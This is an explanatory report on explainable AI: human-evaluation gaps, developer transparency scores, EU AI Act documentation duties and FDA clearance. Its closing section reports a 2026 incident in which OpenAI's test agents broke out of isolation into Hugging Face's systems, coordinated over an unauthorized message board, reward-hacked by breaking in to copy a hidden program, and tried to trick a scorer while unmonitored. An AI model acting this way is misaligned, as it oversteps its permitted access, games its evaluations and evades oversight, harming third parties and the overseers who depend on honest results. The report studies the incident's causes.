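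The researchers then kept only the 253 papers whose title or abstract had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people read and scored each paper. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation, and 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had one. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report, reports 126 instead and quotes the researchers as saying they had expected 30–40%.

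The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that passed the second search, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation. That search did not include the words "study" or "participants". The abstract of Bansal's paper refers to "user studies", so the search would have missed it despite its 1,626 recruits. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%. But it may be higher still, judging by two earlier reviews they cite. One found that a fifth of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested explanations with users, and the other found that eight of 25 papers on a single branch of AI had done so.

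Even if the share is one in five, most published explanation methods would have no evidence that they help anyone. Many of the existing tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Researchers often just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. The apartment and maze experiments show that people may understand a model, or say they like it, and still follow its mistakes, which such questions can fail to detect.

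Explanations most need testing with people when someone claims they will help users decide. Not every explanation needs such a test, and Suh and colleagues accept that scientists who use a model to discover a physical principle can check the principle directly.

### Telling people why an architecture was chosen

No participant in these experiments was told why designers had chosen an architecture, or that nobody knew why it worked, so the experiments don't directly test whether an unexplained architectural choice changes people's trust, or whether it should.

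Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a design rationale. All their participants could see eight facts about each apartment, so those with the two-feature model may have thought it was ignoring useful information. The researchers suggest that people might have viewed the model differently if they had known that the other six features would not improve its performance. Telling them this would have given them a design rationale that bears on what the model can do, but the researchers did not test its effect.

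Researchers could directly test whether unexplained architectural choices undermine trust by giving four groups of radiologists the same network and the same record of its errors. The first group would also receive a well-supported reason for the architecture, the second a plausible but false reason, the third a statement that nobody knows why the design works, and the fourth no information about the design. The researchers would then compare how often each group accepted the network's correct and incorrect readings. Detecting an effect as small as a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 people in each group, so a first version might have to use volunteers and a simpler task.

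If true and false reasons raised acceptance equally, design rationales would be increasing people's trust without helping them judge when to trust the network. Bansal's results with written arguments make this plausible. It would be more encouraging if a reason changed people's behaviour only where it applied. For example, radiologists who learned that a layer gives the same answer when the patient stands slightly to the left might accept more readings of off-centre films but remain just as careful with films from a portable machine.

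## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Researchers could run that experiment with real design rationales only if a developer had some and was willing to share them. Developers' published documents are observational evidence of what they share. A company that expects to look good may publish more, and when a document gives no reason for a design, readers can't tell whether the company had a reason.

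### Missing reasons and withheld reasons

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's architecture or size, citing competition and safety. Readers didn't know whether the company's engineers could justify the design beyond pointing to test scores. Shazeer, by contrast, published the gated linear unit in full and admitted that he couldn't explain its success.

GPT-6 Astra resembles GPT-4 in this respect. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research on pre-training (the first, longest stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). This description is too general to identify a design choice. An independent directory entry, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the architecture and the number of weights as undisclosed, though it is only a secondary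 source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, but the form is mainly about data.

OpenAI has been more open about the limits of its tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded the card's alignment section to warn that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. A hospital would probably find this warning more useful than knowing how many layers the model has.

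Hugging Face documented its open model, SmolLM3, in far more detail. It explained that the team used one embedding table for both input and output so that the model would fit on phones, and it reported which alternatives the team tried and how they scored. For many choices, the only reason given is a test result, but outsiders can see which choices the team could explain and which it had only tested. They can't do this for Astra. The comparison is not quite fair, since SmolLM3 is a small model and its makers had less to lose by publishing their methods.

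### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The scores are based on a list of indicators, each describing one kind of information that a company could publish and what would count as publishing it. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

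The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven of the 13 submitted their own reports. The team gathered public information on the other six, partly with AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed. Their developers have since released newer models, so the scores are evidence of the companies' disclosure practices in 2025.

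The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, since Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which tied for last. But six companies also scored in 2024 lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). Some companies also stopped publishing particular facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed how much computation it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

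A developer can publish a model's weights without being open about how it made the model. A hospital could download such a model and inspect every weight without learning what data the developer had used. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of the models assessed and scored 30 on average. The group averages imply that the four companies with closed models in the same group averaged about 40.

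The most serious omission for warranted trust may concern testing. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, but it had memorized the answers to 300 of them from its training data. It answered only 500 of the other 700 correctly, or 71%. Someone who trusts the model because of the 80% score is relying on an inflated figure, and an explanation of the architecture would not correct it. Companies also often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations.

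The index measures disclosure, so a high score is not evidence that a company understands its architecture. A company could score well if it fully documented a design that nobody can explain. Keeping a design secret could lower a company's score even if the company understood that design well.

Companies seem to have little commercial reason to disclose more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the least transparent topics, and they ask whether governments should step in.

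### The duty to record reasons in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers, including those who make high-risk systems such as tools for screening job applicants, to write down the reasons for their designs. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a technical file that describes "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The file must also contain signed test reports, accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a plan for monitoring performance after sale. It must also describe the "system architecture", which here means how the software components fit together and is broader than the architecture of a neural network.

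Annex XI covers general-purpose models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. According to Prighter's copy of *Annex XI*, it uses the same phrase about design choices and also requires developers to document the architecture and the number of weights. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) adds that the information should suit the model's size and risk profile, so the developer of a small, low-risk model could presumably write less.

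The files required under the two duties are for different readers. Under the rule for high-risk systems, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, the provider must prepare the file before putting the system on the market. This file is for national authorities and notified bodies (organizations that check whether products comply). Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the developer of a general-purpose model must give its file to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request.

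| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write the file | The system's provider | The model's provider, with exceptions for some open-source models |
| Who may read it | National authorities and notified bodies | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Position in October 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The duty applies, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

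The European Union introduced the postponement in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the Act. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, a category that included medical devices in the 2024 Act. A hospital buying a neural network that analyzes X-rays in 2026 therefore can't assume the AI Act has required the supplier to record the reasons for its design choices.

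Neither file has to be public. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model is entitled to a shorter document under Annex XII. That document includes the architecture and the number of weights, according to SpringLex's copy of the annex, but it does not have to include the reasons for the design. If a firm used Astra to draft X-ray reports, the firm could learn what kind of network Astra was, and the AI Office could ask OpenAI why it had built Astra that way. The radiologist would have no right to either document under these rules.

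Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Its documentation form includes an entry for how and why they made key design choices in training. On Wan and colleagues' index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies. Most of the difference came from information about distribution and use, such as usage policies, so it is not evidence that signing makes a company explain its architecture.

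### Whether a test result counts as a rationale

The Act does not define "rationale". If the provider of the twelve-measurement X-ray model wrote, "We chose this version because it did best in our ablations," that would be a rationale in ordinary English, because it gives the team's reason for the choice. The wording of the annexes does not require a theory of why the choice worked.

However, a single sentence would probably not be enough, because Article 11 requires the file to give authorities clear, comprehensive information for assessing compliance. The annexes also require the provider to state its assumptions. Here, the team assumed that its test films resembled those that hospitals will take, and that the winning version's advantage was not due to luck.

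A fuller record would let an inspector check the second assumption. For example, the twelve-measurement model might have misread 81 of 1,000 held-out films and the twenty-measurement model 84. Chance could easily produce a difference of three films, so the inspector would learn that the choice was close to arbitrary. That need not count against the model. If both versions are about equally accurate for every group of patients, there is no important reason to prefer one, and the team can honestly give "either would do" as its rationale.

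The most plausible reading is therefore that an ablation result can satisfy the duty if the provider also describes the alternatives, the data, the measure of success and the likely effect of chance. A regulator or court could require more or less than this. The duty is useful even when nobody can explain a design, because the provider would have to admit this to the authorities, who could then ask for more testing.

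### How US regulators clear medical devices

US regulators judge a medical neural network mainly by comparing it with existing products. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one that is already legally sold and has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

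The maker of a new X-ray network might therefore run it on the same films as a network the FDA has already cleared, and compare their error rates. The maker has to describe its technology, but it can meet the standard without a theory of why its architecture works. The FDA likewise approves some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. But drug makers normally have to run clinical trials, and many 510(k) applications include none. Comparing a new device with an older one is also only as good a test as the older device allows, and the FDA may have cleared that device by comparison with a still older one.

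Regulators also have to deal with differences between retrained copies of a network. US law allows the FDA to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, and Annex IV requires European providers to describe any planned changes. The tests in such a plan probably matter more to a hospital than the reasons for the original architecture, because they determine whether anyone will notice when an update makes the network worse for some patients.

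### What investigators named as causes of the Hugging Face incident

If unexplained architectural choices endanger people, investigators should sometimes find them among the causes of a serious failure. One of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models were running as agents, planning and carrying out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test whether they could exploit security flaws in software.

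*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

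OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed:

- The agents looked for ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. During training, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, which reinforced the behaviour.
- They rarely gave up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.
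- They communicated without permission. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that they extended the habit to unofficial channels.
- They adopted one another's goals. One agent recognized that it should not attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI also blames its own inadequate precautions. It ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers or the automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. People had noticed warning signs even without the monitors. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff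 advised them that they did not need to stop it.

OpenAI does not list a choice of neural network architecture among the causes. The technical report announces a new "security architecture", but this term refers to the arrangement of computers and network controls.

This omission is only weak evidence that the architecture played no part. OpenAI studied the models' written reasoning, their actions and records of their training. Those records could show that the agents cheated more as training went on, but not whether a network with a different architecture would have done the same. To find out, researchers would need to train several architectures on the same tasks and compare the results.

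After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, first with the simple instructions the company uses for research and then with the instructions and surrounding software it gives customers. In preliminary results, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The network's architecture and weights were the same in both setups, so even a complete explanation of the architecture could not have predicted the difference by itself. Knowing how the model behaved in each setup would have been more useful.

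The incident also left some questions open, partly because OpenAI withheld information and partly because nobody knew the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, report that the company removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI looked into this but concluded only that rewarding complex forms of cheating "may have contributed". METR, the research organization where Wijk and Cotra work, wants future investigators to determine which training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

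The AI Act's duty to record design choices might not have helped such an inquiry. Agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. Annex XI applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so OpenAI probably did not have to prepare a file on that model.
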